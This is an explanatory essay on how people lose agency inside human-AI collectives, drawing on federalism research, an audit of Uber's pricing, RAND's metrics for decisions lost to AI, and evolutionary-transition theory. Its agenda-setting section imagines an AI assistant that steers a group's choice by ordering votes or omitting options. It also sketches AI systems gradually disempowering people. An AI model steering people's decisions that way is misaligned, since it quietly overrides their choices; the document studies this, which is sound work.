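# Protecting individual human agency inside tightly integrated human-AI collective systems

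## People as parts of a larger whole: what is to be protected

A human-AI collective is a group of people and AI systems so interdependent that nobody can trace its decisions to individual members. People join such groups because the whole can do what no member could do alone. But decisions they used to make alone, such as which work to take or which account of events to believe, start to come from a process they can neither inspect nor change. Protecting individual agency inside a collective means keeping some of those decisions with the person while preserving the benefits of acting together.

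Federations have the longest record with a similar problem. In the United States, Switzerland or India, member states share a common government and keep some powers for themselves. For over two centuries, the people who write federal constitutions have tried to prevent encroachment, in which the common government makes a decision that the agreed rules leave to the states. They have reserved powers to the states, given them votes and vetoes, left them their own taxes and set up courts to rule on disputes. A safeguard is any such arrangement that deters, blocks or reverses encroachment. Some safeguards have lasted and many have failed. It is far from obvious that any of them would protect a person, who is a much weaker member than a state.

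### A driver and a pricing system

Ride-hailing is an early, incomplete example. Until 2023, Uber drivers in London could work out roughly what a trip would pay, because the fare depended on distance and time and Uber took a fixed share, most recently 25 percent. Uber then introduced dynamic pricing. The passenger's price and the driver's fee now vary separately, depending on the place, the hour, the chance of a cancellation and other factors Uber does not disclose. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

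In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared drivers' pay and Uber's cut before and after the change. With a nonprofit that represents gig workers, they gathered records that 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law, and analyzed 1.5 million trips. Average pay per hour logged in, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Uber's average cut stayed at 25 percent, but its median cut rose to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than 50 percent. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

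The researchers also tested whether drivers' experience still helped. They trained statistical models to predict pay from over 60 details of each trip. A model trained on 2022 trips did worse on 2023 trips than simply guessing the average, while a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. So what drivers knew about when and where to work suddenly lost much of its value, and they could probably rebuild that knowledge only if Uber kept the new system unchanged.

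These drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 in the country, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. Demand and driver numbers were also changing, so the study cannot show that the pricing system caused the fall in pay. For agency, though, how the change was made matters more than the pay. One driver said that drivers had accepted the new terms "because we do not have any other option".

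Susan, a driver in Nairobi interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, said that refusing trips lowers her rating, and that she ends up in places where she feels unsafe: "you still accept the request so that you don't lose your rating". Some of the British drivers suspected that refusing jobs brought them fewer offers, but they had no way to check. In both cases, drivers can still refuse a trip but cannot tell what the consequences will be.

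The example is incomplete because people at Uber chose the pricing rule, so outsiders can still identify who made the decision, and because drivers leave the system when they go home. But companies use algorithms to hire and dismiss workers, assign tasks and set pay, and Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the practice has spread from delivery and taxis into cleaning, care work and translation.

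### Agency, autonomy and the two ways to lose a decision

Here, a unit is a component of a larger whole, such as a member state in a federation or a person in a human-AI collective. The center is the part of the whole that decides for all units. In a federation, the center is the federal government; in a collective, it is the AI systems and the people who operate them. For the London driver, the center is Uber and its software.

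Agency is a person's capacity to set goals, choose among real options and act on the choice. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research institute RAND, calls it "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value" in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Agency comes in degrees, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven parts: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about what each option is worth, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. The list helps identify which part of agency a person has lost. The London drivers, for example, still decided which trips to take, but for a time they could not form sound expectations about them.

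Joining a larger whole does not in itself reduce a person's agency. People need not lose agency when they hand over the means of reaching a goal. A passenger in a driverless car, for example, chooses the destination and leaves the steering to the machine. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI, similarly distinguishes agency, which concerns who initiates an action and with what intention, from control, which concerns the operations that carry it out. Agency also does not require independence from others. Walsh and Hoff (2024), in *The agency paradox*, argue that social connections and support shape agency, as does personal freedom. Boudreaux says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, since he can now build software that he could not build before.

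Autonomy here means a unit's power to make final decisions on some matters without the center's permission, which is a narrower meaning than on Chai and Railton's list. A person can have autonomy but little agency, for example when they are free to choose but all their options are bad.

The center can take a decision from a unit in two ways. AI absorbs a decision when it makes the decision itself, as Uber's software does with the driver's fee. AI mediates a decision when it shapes the options or the discussion but leaves the choice to a person. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes how clients on online marketplaces such as Upwork and Taskrabbit pick the freelancer, while search rankings and ratings influence who gets the offers. Mediation is harder to notice because the client does make a choice and never learns about the freelancers ranked too low to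 be seen. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) treats both as ways people lose decisions to AI.

### What makes integration tight

Many people use AI without belonging to anything like a collective. Integration becomes tight when a person depends on the system for things they can no longer do without it. Boudreaux expects this dependence to make it hard for people to regain control over decisions they have lost, because they may lack the skill to take them back and because removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

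Speed has a similar effect even on people who keep their skills. *AI as Strategist* (2026) draws on experiments with AI in the role of strategist and describes a possible world in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day and human decision-makers are reduced to "helpless observers". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) predicts that people will respond to faster AI activity by governing the conditions for decisions instead of reviewing each one. That may be the best available response, but it means the ordinary member of a collective seldom encounters a decision while someone could still change it.

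People's memory of their own lives also needs protection. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) imagines a personal assistant that monitors its user's work, messages and health all day and judges what deserves attention. Much of what the user knows about their own life would then reach them through the assistant. The Uber drivers were already in a mild version of this position. The company held the record of their working lives, and when drivers obtained it by legal request, it typically came as 40 to 45 files, with no identifier to link a passenger's fare to the driver's payment for the same trip.

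The last ingredient is having no workable way to act alone. Apraham, a 74-year-old driver in Beirut, told Human Rights Watch that he used to work for a car service with a stable salary and company cars. The firm closed in 2015, when Uber entered the market, and he became one of Uber's first drivers in the country. Nobody forbade him to work elsewhere, but his old job no longer existed.

If integration went far enough, there might be no individual agent left inside to protect. The philosopher Carol Rovane (2019) defines a group agent as a group of human beings that meets the condition of individual agency, and so can function as an agent in its own right. Most philosophers would say that the members remain agents too, but Rovane (2014) argues that they do not. Chai and Railton side with the majority, holding that an organized group can consist of agents and also be one. If Rovane is right,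 safeguards have to work before a collective becomes fully unified, because afterwards no separate member remains to use them. On the majority view, safeguards could still help later, though a member with few independent capacities would benefit little from them.

### Federation and delegation

*Comparative Conclusions* (Watts, 2005), a survey of how federations divide power, gives the standard account of a federation, which has two or more orders of government under one constitution. One order provides shared rule for certain purposes, the other self-rule through the governments of the member states, and each has the final say on some matters.

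Delegation can look the same as federation from day to day, but the central government can end it. A national government may let a city run its own buses and schools for decades and then take the job back. Watts notes that some scholars avoid the word "decentralization" for federations because it suggests power flowing down from the top. They prefer "non-centralization", meaning that the constitution disperses power. The distinction is not always clear. India's constitution of 1950 allows the federal government to take over state matters in an emergency, and it has often done so. Canada's federal government holds powers to override provincial laws, but almost all of them have fallen into disuse.

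By this test, Uber drivers' freedom to choose their own hours is delegation rather than autonomy, because the company grants it and can redesign it, much as it redesigned pay. Personal assistants seem to reverse the relation, since in Ferreira's scheme the user delegates to the AI under a mandate that the user can revoke. But Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. The owner, often a vendor, can still suspend the assistant or shut it down, even if the user has come to depend on it.

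Origins matter as well. The United States, Switzerland and Australia grew out of separate units that joined together, and their constitutions list the powers of the new center and leave everything unlisted to the states. Belgium and Spain became federal when a unitary state passed powers downward. There the constitution usually does the opposite, and what nobody listed stays with the center. (Canada and India combined the two processes, and both gave unlisted matters to the center.)

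A human-AI collective fits neither pattern well. Its human members exist before it does, like the states that founded the American union, and on that reasoning they should keep whatever they have not handed over. But they join one at a time and accept terms the center wrote, rather than drafting them together. "You just tick that you've read and understood," Agnes, another Nairobi driver, told Human Rights Watch. In this respect they are more like regions in a devolving state, which hold the powers the center chose to pass down.

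### Human control of AI and the agency of each person

Much writing on AI safety is about whether humans will stay in control of AI. Preserving the agency of each person inside a system is a different aim, and a collective can stay in control of its AI while its members lose their agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and it separately lists risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

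Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) explain why the aims diverge in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that anyone making a claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. For example, a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the expense of the people it governs, which leaves humans in control even though most of them have less of it than before.

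Uber's pricing shows the same split on a small scale. Nothing in the audit suggests that the software escaped its operators' control. Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber kept £8.47, before its other costs, from each hour a driver spent on trips in the two years to February 2022, and £11.70 after dynamic pricing. Uber reached the goal it had set, but most of the drivers the researchers could compare became less able to reach their own.

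Proposals to keep "humans" in charge need to specify which humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that meaningful agency may come to depend on authority over an AI system's objectives, operating boundaries and intervention procedures. Ten directors could hold that authority on behalf of ten million users. Human control is therefore not enough for individual agency, though it is probably still necessary, since people have little prospect of directing their own lives if nobody can shield them from an uncontrolled system. Chin and colleagues add that control is not always zero-sum, because operators and users can lose it together.

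### How a person differs from a member state

The comparison with federations is weakest where it treats persons and states as the same kind of unit.

- A state has a legislature, courts, a treasury and police, and in some federations troops. It can use them to resist or simply to delay. The European Union is not a full federation, but its members have this power. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives platform workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. A driver who dislikes a new pay formula has no legislature in which to stall it.
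- The center can change what a person wants. It can try this with a state too, but a state contains parties, officials, judges and newspapers that disagree with one another, and some of them will usually object. Chin and colleagues describe the individual as the smallest entity in their framework, with no sub-entities inside. They warn that when recommender systems and AI-generated content shift someone's goals, the shift can feel from the inside like an authentic change of preference. A person's consent is therefore weaker evidence than a state's that the center has respected the unit.
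- A federation has dozens of units and a collective may have millions. The United States has 50 states, and each can watch the center, notice a breach and call the others. Among about 100,000 British Uber drivers, it took a nonprofit, a university team and two years of work to establish what had happened to the pay of 258.

Unlike a state, which normally belongs to a single federation, a person can belong to several collectives at once, as Agnes has worked for several platforms. How much this advantage helps her depends on whether the platforms treat her differently from one another.

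A person also has a stronger moral claim to protection than a state, which matters only for the sake of the people in it. When American states invoked their autonomy to defend slavery and later racial segregation, protecting that autonomy meant abandoning many of the people who lived there. A person's agency matters whether or not it serves anyone else, though it has limits where exercising it would harm others. Under subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it, a unit's claim to decide depends on its ability. A person's claim does not lapse when the center would choose better. People ordinarily think that an adult may decide whom to marry or what work to do even if someone else, or an AI system, would decide more wisely.

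## How AI systems take decisions out of people's hands

Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have tried to find a way to measure the loss of decisions to AI. Their RAND report uses social choice theory, which The Strategy Bridge's *Social Choice* describes as the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective choices. They start with a group of people who decide together, add AI systems to it, and work out who can still decide anything. Their model concerns collective agency, meaning people's capacity to shape outcomes jointly, and needs some extension to cover decisions people make alone.

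### Counting the groups that can decide

A decisive coalition is a set of members whose agreement settles the group's choice whatever the others want. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form one. Any four do too, but they would still be decisive with one fewer. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. This committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of picking three people out of five.

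Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows which groups can determine the outcome of a decision. The size of the minimal coalitions shows how many members have to agree, and their composition shows how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems. The metrics do not depend on what is being decided, so a researcher could in principle use them on both a hospital and a parliament.

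An invented example, not taken from the RAND report, shows how the metrics change. Five people run a housing cooperative and decide by majority. They then give two of the five seats to AI systems that always vote alike, perhaps because both run on the same model. The committee now has, in effect, one member with two votes and three with one vote each, which voting theorists would write as (2, 1, 1, 1) with a quota of 3. The four minimal winning coalitions are the AI bloc with any one of the three people, and all three people together, so the people can overrule the bloc only if they are unanimous.

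The Banzhaf index measures this imbalance by counting swings, the cases in which a member's departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. The cooperative has eight winning coalitions. The AI bloc has a swing in six of them, three with one person and three with two people. It has no swing when all three people side with it, because they would win without it. Each person has only two swings, one as the AI bloc's only ally and one when all three people vote together against it. The AI bloc therefore has 6 of the 12 swings, or half the voting power, with two fifths of the seats.

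The extra power comes entirely from voting alike. Two AI systems that voted independently would each have a fifth of the power, the same as everyone else. The table shows what happens as the cooperative gives more seats to AI systems that vote as a bloc.

| AI seats | Smallest groups that can decide | AI share of voting power | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any three people | 0% | 20% |
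| 1 | Any three members | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | The AI bloc and one person, or all three people | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | The AI bloc alone | 100% | 0% |

The people give up their seats one at a time, but their combined power falls from 100 percent to 80, then 50, then zero. At the end two people still vote, but their votes never change the result. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect this acceleration, which a count of seats would miss.

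The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which isn't true of real voters. If one of the three people in the cooperative always follows the AI's recommendation, the AI bloc always has the third vote it needs, and the other two people have no power. Boudreaux told RAND that he lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything because he worries he would accept whatever it gave him. How people use AI advice can therefore affect voting power as much as the number of seats does.

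### Removing people and adding AI systems

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose control of decisions. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. Suppose the cooperative abolishes two seats and leaves the work to software, so that three people remain and any two of them can decide. If everyone votes at random, the chance that one member's vote settles the outcome rises from three in eight to one in two. The remaining members therefore gain power, while the two who left have none. The minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people, so the change is visible only in their size.

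AI enfranchisement is the pathway in the table in which AI systems become members of the group that decides. Some proposals would do this deliberately. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature in which millions of personal AI systems, each trained on one person's needs and political preferences, debate and vote on that person's behalf. The system could ask the person to vote directly on the issues they care about most. If the proxies differed as much as their owners do, the distribution of power might hardly change. But if millions of proxies ran on two or three models, they could share errors and leanings, and would then vote as a bloc on issues their owners had not looked at.

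In both of these pathways, AI takes over the decisions. In the third, agenda control, people keep their seats and their votes, but AI shapes which options they vote on. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

### Setting the agenda

A second invented example shows how much power comes just from setting the order of votes. Three members of the cooperative have money for one project and rank the options differently.

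| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Roof | Lift | Garden |
| Tom | Lift | Garden | Roof |
| Farah | Garden | Roof | Lift |

Ines and Farah prefer the roof to the lift, Ines and Tom prefer the lift to the garden, and Tom and Farah prefer the garden to the roof. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

An AI assistant now schedules the votes, first between two options and then between the winner and the third. If it starts with the lift and the garden, the lift wins and then loses to the roof. If it starts with the garden and the roof, the garden wins and then loses to the lift. Whichever option comes last wins, so whoever sets the order picks the project, even though every member votes freely and sincerely and nobody breaks a rule.

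Thinking ahead does not help the members much. Suppose they know the order of the votes and can work out that if the lift wins the first round, the roof will win the second. Tom and Farah both prefer the garden to the roof, so they will vote for the garden in the first round, and the garden will win. But an assistant that accounts for this can choose a different order and still get any of the three results.

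Preferences do not always form a circle, and when one option beats all the others, the order of votes doesn't change the outcome as long as people vote sincerely. But an agenda setter can still do a lot to steer complicated decisions. In the standard mathematical model of policy choice, when options differ along three or more dimensions, a majority and the agenda setter nearly always both prefer some alternative to the current proposal, unless that proposal is already the setter's favorite.

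Leaving an option out is even simpler. If the assistant never mentions the roof, the lift beats the garden by two votes to one, although two of the three members would have preferred the roof to the lift. Any two members can still outvote the third, so a researcher who looked only at the voting record would conclude that all three have equal power. The metrics are therefore of little use against agenda control unless someone also records where the options came from.

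AI systems may soon write policy options as well as sort them. AI Frontiers reports that computer scientists are developing "generative social choice", in which AI systems learn people's preferences and draft policy proposals that a large majority would accept. This could help groups find compromises that nobody had thought of. But if a large majority would accept any of several proposals that benefit different people, the software would be making a political choice by selecting one.

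A group could keep some control by deciding for itself what the software may exclude. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) begins a formal study of how to derive a group's consent from the consent of its members. At this stage, the group only rules out the options it finds indefensible and does not pick a winner, much as the operators of an automated power grid decide which actions the system may take without human approval. In the cooperative, this would stop the assistant from dropping the roof option on its own. It would not help with an option that the assistant never generated or never showed.

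### The end state and the way back

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the loss of agency has a formal end point, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The bottom row of the cooperative's table is an example. Defining this state lets people measure how far they are from it.

The definition needs to be used with the other metrics, because it also fits groups with no AI in them. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and nobody would call that a loss of human agency. A human dictator also fits the definition. The end state would be a loss of agency to AI because its one coalition contains no people. Most people would also lose agency because that coalition is small.

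Social choice theory can also represent decisions that a person makes alone, which connects the model to individual autonomy. If Ines and Tom each choose their own work, each is a decisive coalition of one for that choice. No single minimal coalition can then be decisive for all choices, because Ines alone can settle her work and Tom alone can settle his. So a society in which even two people each keep a private decision has not reached the end state, although it may be close. People could also lose individual autonomy while keeping strong majorities in every parliament and company board, if those bodies, advised by AI, took over one personal decision after another.

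RAND's interview with Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be permanent: people would have lost skills, removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly, and AI systems that controlled every decision would have to decide to give power back. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar add an economic mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. People who try to learn for themselves also add to the shared knowledge. As the MIT Stone Center explains, AI agents reduce the incentive to make that effort, and modestly accurate AI can leave people better off while very accurate AI does more harm than good. The model has a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge. This is also theory, but it gives a reason why a community that had relied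 on excellent AI for a generation might have nobody left to take over.

### What RAND recommends

Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which alternatives people see. Current evaluations cover a model's capabilities, safety and alignment, but not these effects. They also want organizations and governments to track the makeup of decisive coalitions over the years, because people can be gradually disempowered without any single step looking catastrophic. Finally, they want organizations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary, which requires maintaining the relevant expertise and institutions.

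Boudreaux suggests some warning signs that are easier to observe than coalitions, including how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. In June 2026 he said the team was still developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use on new models. The report therefore identifies what to measure but does not yet show how much agency people have lost.

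The recommendation with the most direct effect is to require a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Its value depends on how high the minimum is. In the cooperative with two AI seats, a "human in the loop" rule requiring every decisive coalition to include at least one person would change nothing, because every such coalition already does. The AI bloc would keep half the voting power. If the rule required two people, the AI bloc would need two allies instead of one, and its share would fall to a quarter, the same as each person's.

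RAND's metrics can also miss a loss of individual agency. London's Uber drivers belonged to no decisive coalition over the fare formula before or after dynamic pricing, so the metrics would probably have shown no change for that decision, even though the drivers lost much of their ability to predict what a trip would pay. The metrics also require a record of who took part in which decision. They should work best for boards, courts and legislatures, and worst in a tightly integrated collective, where nobody can trace decisions to separate members.

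### When the parts become one individual

The RAND model treats people and AI systems as separate members of a group, however unequal they become. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening of an article in which evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether growing interdependence could instead fuse humans and AI into one unit of natural selection. This would be a major evolutionary transition in individuality, in which entities that once lived and reproduced independently become parts of a larger one. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies, and in each case the parts lost much of their autonomy.

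An individual in the evolutionary sense must reproduce as a unit, not just reason and act as one like the group agents that philosophers such as Rovane discuss. A honeybee colony qualifies because colonies differ from one another and produce daughter colonies that resemble them. A human-AI composite would qualify only if the composite itself reproduced and passed on its traits, with some composites leaving more descendants than others. Even deep dependence is not enough by itself. Humans have depended on language and tools throughout their history, and *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) counts both among the inventions that redirected human evolution without creating a new individual.

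The condition is strict, but an outside rule can make the parts meet it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell with a red-glowing and a green-glowing strain of the same bacterium. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept half the communities and used two samples from each to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over completely within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the mixture survived. Their rule made selection act on whole communities, which countered the green cells' advantage within each one.

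Rainey calls such an external rule a scaffold. He expects that under prolonged selection the partners would come to depend on each other so closely that they would no longer need the scaffold. This expectation comes from theoretical models, not from the experiment with the two strains.

A law could serve as a scaffold for humans. Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and requires parents to copy what their devices have learned to their children's devices. Each person-device pair would then differ from other pairs, leave offspring and pass on its traits. Some of this already happens when parents give a child an old phone with their apps and subscriptions on it. In 2023 Rainey considered such a transition "imminently realizable" and warned that a state or a religious group could tamper with what children inherit. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary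 transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing his article, places the article in a line of enquiry "more speculative" than the others.

Two practical obstacles to selection among families seem serious. A human generation lasts decades, while companies replace AI models within months, so a child would inherit settings for a system that no longer existed. And when a vendor sends the same update to every device, the update erases the differences between families that selection would need.

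### Three routes

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI might approach such a union. "Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within. Humans made AI, whereas most known transitions united lineages that already existed.

On one route, AI systems persist without reproducing and accumulate improvements as developers retrain and update them. They also influence how people communicate and decide. Rainey thinks current large language models broadly fit this description. Only the people would reproduce, but their success would increasingly depend on how well they fit in with the AI. This route is the closest to the central case of a human-AI collective, but it does not meet Rainey's own condition because the human-AI composite leaves no offspring. It would be a borderline case if institutions allowed people to have children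 only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

A different route starts with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. They could then form partnerships with people, as species do in symbiosis. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes an "ecosystem scenario" in which AI variants compete with little oversight and those best at persisting and spreading succeed. This process does not favor usefulness to people for its own sake. Rainey expects conflicts of interest between the partners and says they would need some way to police one another or choose different partners.

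The remaining route is the inherited device, where AI becomes part of how children develop. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. It requires only a stable rule that links parents' AI to their children's AI, and the AI does not have to reproduce by itself.

Rainey calls this analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he does not predict a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists more modest early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see today: AI influences whom people meet and which jobs and schools they get into, people and AI shape each other's behavior, and people rely on AI for memory and coordination. These signs show dependence but don't show that composites reproduce.

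Shi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about minds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. Shi sorts human-AI relations into five levels, from a tool that a person can drop without changing their habits to a system that shares a person's representation of events and revises it with them. According to Shi, AI that organizes information for people is common, stable two-way routines between people and AI are emerging, and the highest level is "not established". Shi adds that evolutionary and cognitive integration can occur separately, so a collective might merge its members' thinking without becoming a biological unit, or the reverse.

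### The precedent of the mitochondrion

The evolutionary account matters for agency mainly because of what it implies about the weaker partner. Around two billion years ago, two microbes formed an association that produced the complex cell, the kind that makes up all animals and plants. One, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. This much is well established. Rainey (2023) cites genetic evidence that genes in the nucleus resemble those of living archaea and genes in mitochondria resemble those of living bacteria.

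Rainey warns that the partner best at coordinating information could end up in control, even if the other partner had created it, because selection acts on the composite regardless of where its parts came from. Humans might then be like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. In the future Rainey and Hochberg sketch, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their description of AI as "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

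Hochberg finds the prospect "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is a reason to expect the whole to do well, but not the people who become its parts. People's interests matter in a way that a mitochondrion's do not, and a person who has become an essential but subordinate component has lost the agency that needs protecting. The analogy is also weaker as a forecast than it looks. Mitochondria became subordinate over a vast number of generations and lost most of their genes, whereas people who cede decisions to AI keep their brains, and their children are born with the same capacities as before.

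### Firms that copy themselves

Companies may offer a faster path than families. They vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce, because training people and rebuilding an organization elsewhere takes a lot of work. Rainey suggests AI could change this. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision procedures in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and let it recruit new staff. The new firm would resemble its parent, and the market would favor the firms that produced such descendants most reliably.

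Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, develops the same idea for businesses in which people and AI agents work together like colleagues. When such a business is copied, the AI agents would carry over its structure and knowledge, and the new firm would hire and train people wherever it still needed them. Schönfeldt argues that this could set off an evolutionary transition that nobody intended. The analysis is theoretical, without data on actual firms, and Schönfeldt presents the results as preliminary.

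Franchise chains already partly resemble this, since a new restaurant receives its recipes, training manuals and procedures from the parent company. But the parent usually keeps control of its branches and can change all of them at once, so they are more like parts of one firm than a population of independent descendants. The same would be true of a company that ran a thousand copies of itself on one central AI system. For selection to work as Rainey and Schönfeldt describe, the copies would have to change independently and pass on their changes.

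Rainey expects that people in such firms would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the AI's routines and decisions. This outcome does not depend on the rest of the theory or require a new individual to evolve, because ordinary competition can replace one kind of organization with another even if neither reproduces. Rainey compares what happens between societies to grey squirrels displacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. If firms whose staff often overrode the AI were slower or more expensive, they could lose customers to firms whose staff rarely did, and the remaining employees would have less say than before.

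## Why federations centralize: the measured record

Competition between firms can move decisions from the parts to the whole. Federations have a much longer history of centralization, a lasting shift of decisions from units to the center, and people have argued about it since the American constitution was new. James Madison thought the states were more likely than the federal government to upset the balance. A century later, the British writer James Bryce judged that the federal government had clearly grown in power. *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) seems to be the first study to measure the shift across several countries and their whole histories. It covers Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States.

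### Scoring two centuries of government

The researchers scored each federation every ten years, from its founding to 2010, in 22 policy fields ranging from agriculture to transport. A score of 1 means only the central government has control, 4 means both levels have equal control, and 7 means only the member states have control. Each field has separate scores for legislation (who makes the rules) and administration (who carries them out). Five more scores cover money, including how much of its revenue a state raises itself and how freely it can borrow. The dataset contains 3,871 observations.

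Earlier quantitative studies relied on budget figures. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, explain why these can mislead. A state that spends a lot of money as the center instructs looks strong in budget figures but decides little. They also object to the Regional Authority Index, the most elaborate alternative, because it looks mainly at institutions, which a state can keep while losing the power to decide. By that index, the self-rule of Canadian provinces, Swiss cantons and American states did not change between 1950 and 2010, although other research shows significant shifts of power.

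Scholars of each country chose the scores after reading laws, court rulings and specialist studies, and noted how confident they were. Outside experts then checked the results. The team concedes that the coding is "to a degree subjective". The team takes no position on whether centralization is good or bad.

### What moved to the center

Dardanelli and Mueller's *Dynamic De/Centralization in Switzerland, 1848–2010* gives the Swiss scores field by field. In the table, a score of 7 means that only the cantons (the Swiss member states) have control.

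| Field | Legislation, 1850 | Legislation, 2010 | Administration, 1850 | Administration, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Social welfare | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Civil law | 7 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Media | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Schools | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of all fields | 5.91 | 2.91 | 6.38 | 4.73 |

In 1850 the Swiss cantons made almost all the rules on farming and welfare. By 2010 the federal government made most of them and the cantons carried them out. The cantons still ran the schools and kept much of their financial independence.

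Five of the six federations became more centralized in legislation, administration and finance. Every legislative change in Australia and Switzerland moved power toward the center, as did 89 percent of those in the United States. Germany and India began fairly centralized, had more mixed records and changed less overall. Since 1980 they have become very slightly less centralized in legislation. Canada had as many decentralizing policy changes as centralizing ones, and it ended up slightly less centralized than it began. By 2010 the average legislative score was about 3 in every federation except Canada, where it was one point higher.

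The shift was mostly gradual. More than three quarters of the legislative changes were of a single point. Centralization was much faster in some decades, such as the 1870s in Switzerland and the 1930s in the United States, but it had noticeably begun in both countries well before the modern welfare state. Over 160 years, small steps moved Swiss lawmaking from "almost exclusively" cantonal to "predominantly" federal.

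### The suspected causes

The classic explanation for centralization is modernization. As people, goods and technology cross state borders, separate state rules become less convenient and more problems extend beyond any one state. This explanation fits most of the federations, but the same change did not always have the same effect. Motor vehicles led to more central control of road transport in Australia and the United States but not in Canada. The growth of the media went along with centralization in Switzerland but not in Germany. Globalization and regional integration, which many scholars expected to matter, had only weak effects.

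People's loyalties also affected centralization. In Switzerland and the United States, citizens came to identify more with the country as a whole, and power moved to the center. In Canada, competing national identities limited this shift. Australians, Germans and Indians identified strongly with the federation from the start, so their countries are a weaker test of whether loyalties matter. Rising expectations of government also contributed, especially the demand for the same welfare services everywhere. Canadian provinces faced similar demands but kept control of several important fields.

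The evidence that wars and economic crises centralize federations is weaker than their reputation suggests. Some bursts of centralization coincided with them, but many steps came in quiet times, and after some wars governments restored much of the old balance. The effect of an economic crisis can also be temporary. *Shifting federalism?* (Schneider and Van Hecke, 2026) uses an index of who controls public money, from -1 for the member states to +1 for the center. In the United States, the index rose from 0.19 in 2007 to 0.31 in 2009, during the financial crisis, then fell to 0.16 a year later. By 2023 it was 0.26, close to the 0.24 of 2000. But federal transfers grew from 25 percent of state budgets to 37 percent over the same period, mostly after 2019. It is too early to know whether this dependence will outlast the pandemic.

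The results for the European Union also show that budget figures can miss some centralization. The treaties of Nice and Lisbon extended majority voting, a real loss of control for individual members, but the EU's index hardly moved. It rose noticeably only in 2021, when the EU began its pandemic recovery fund.

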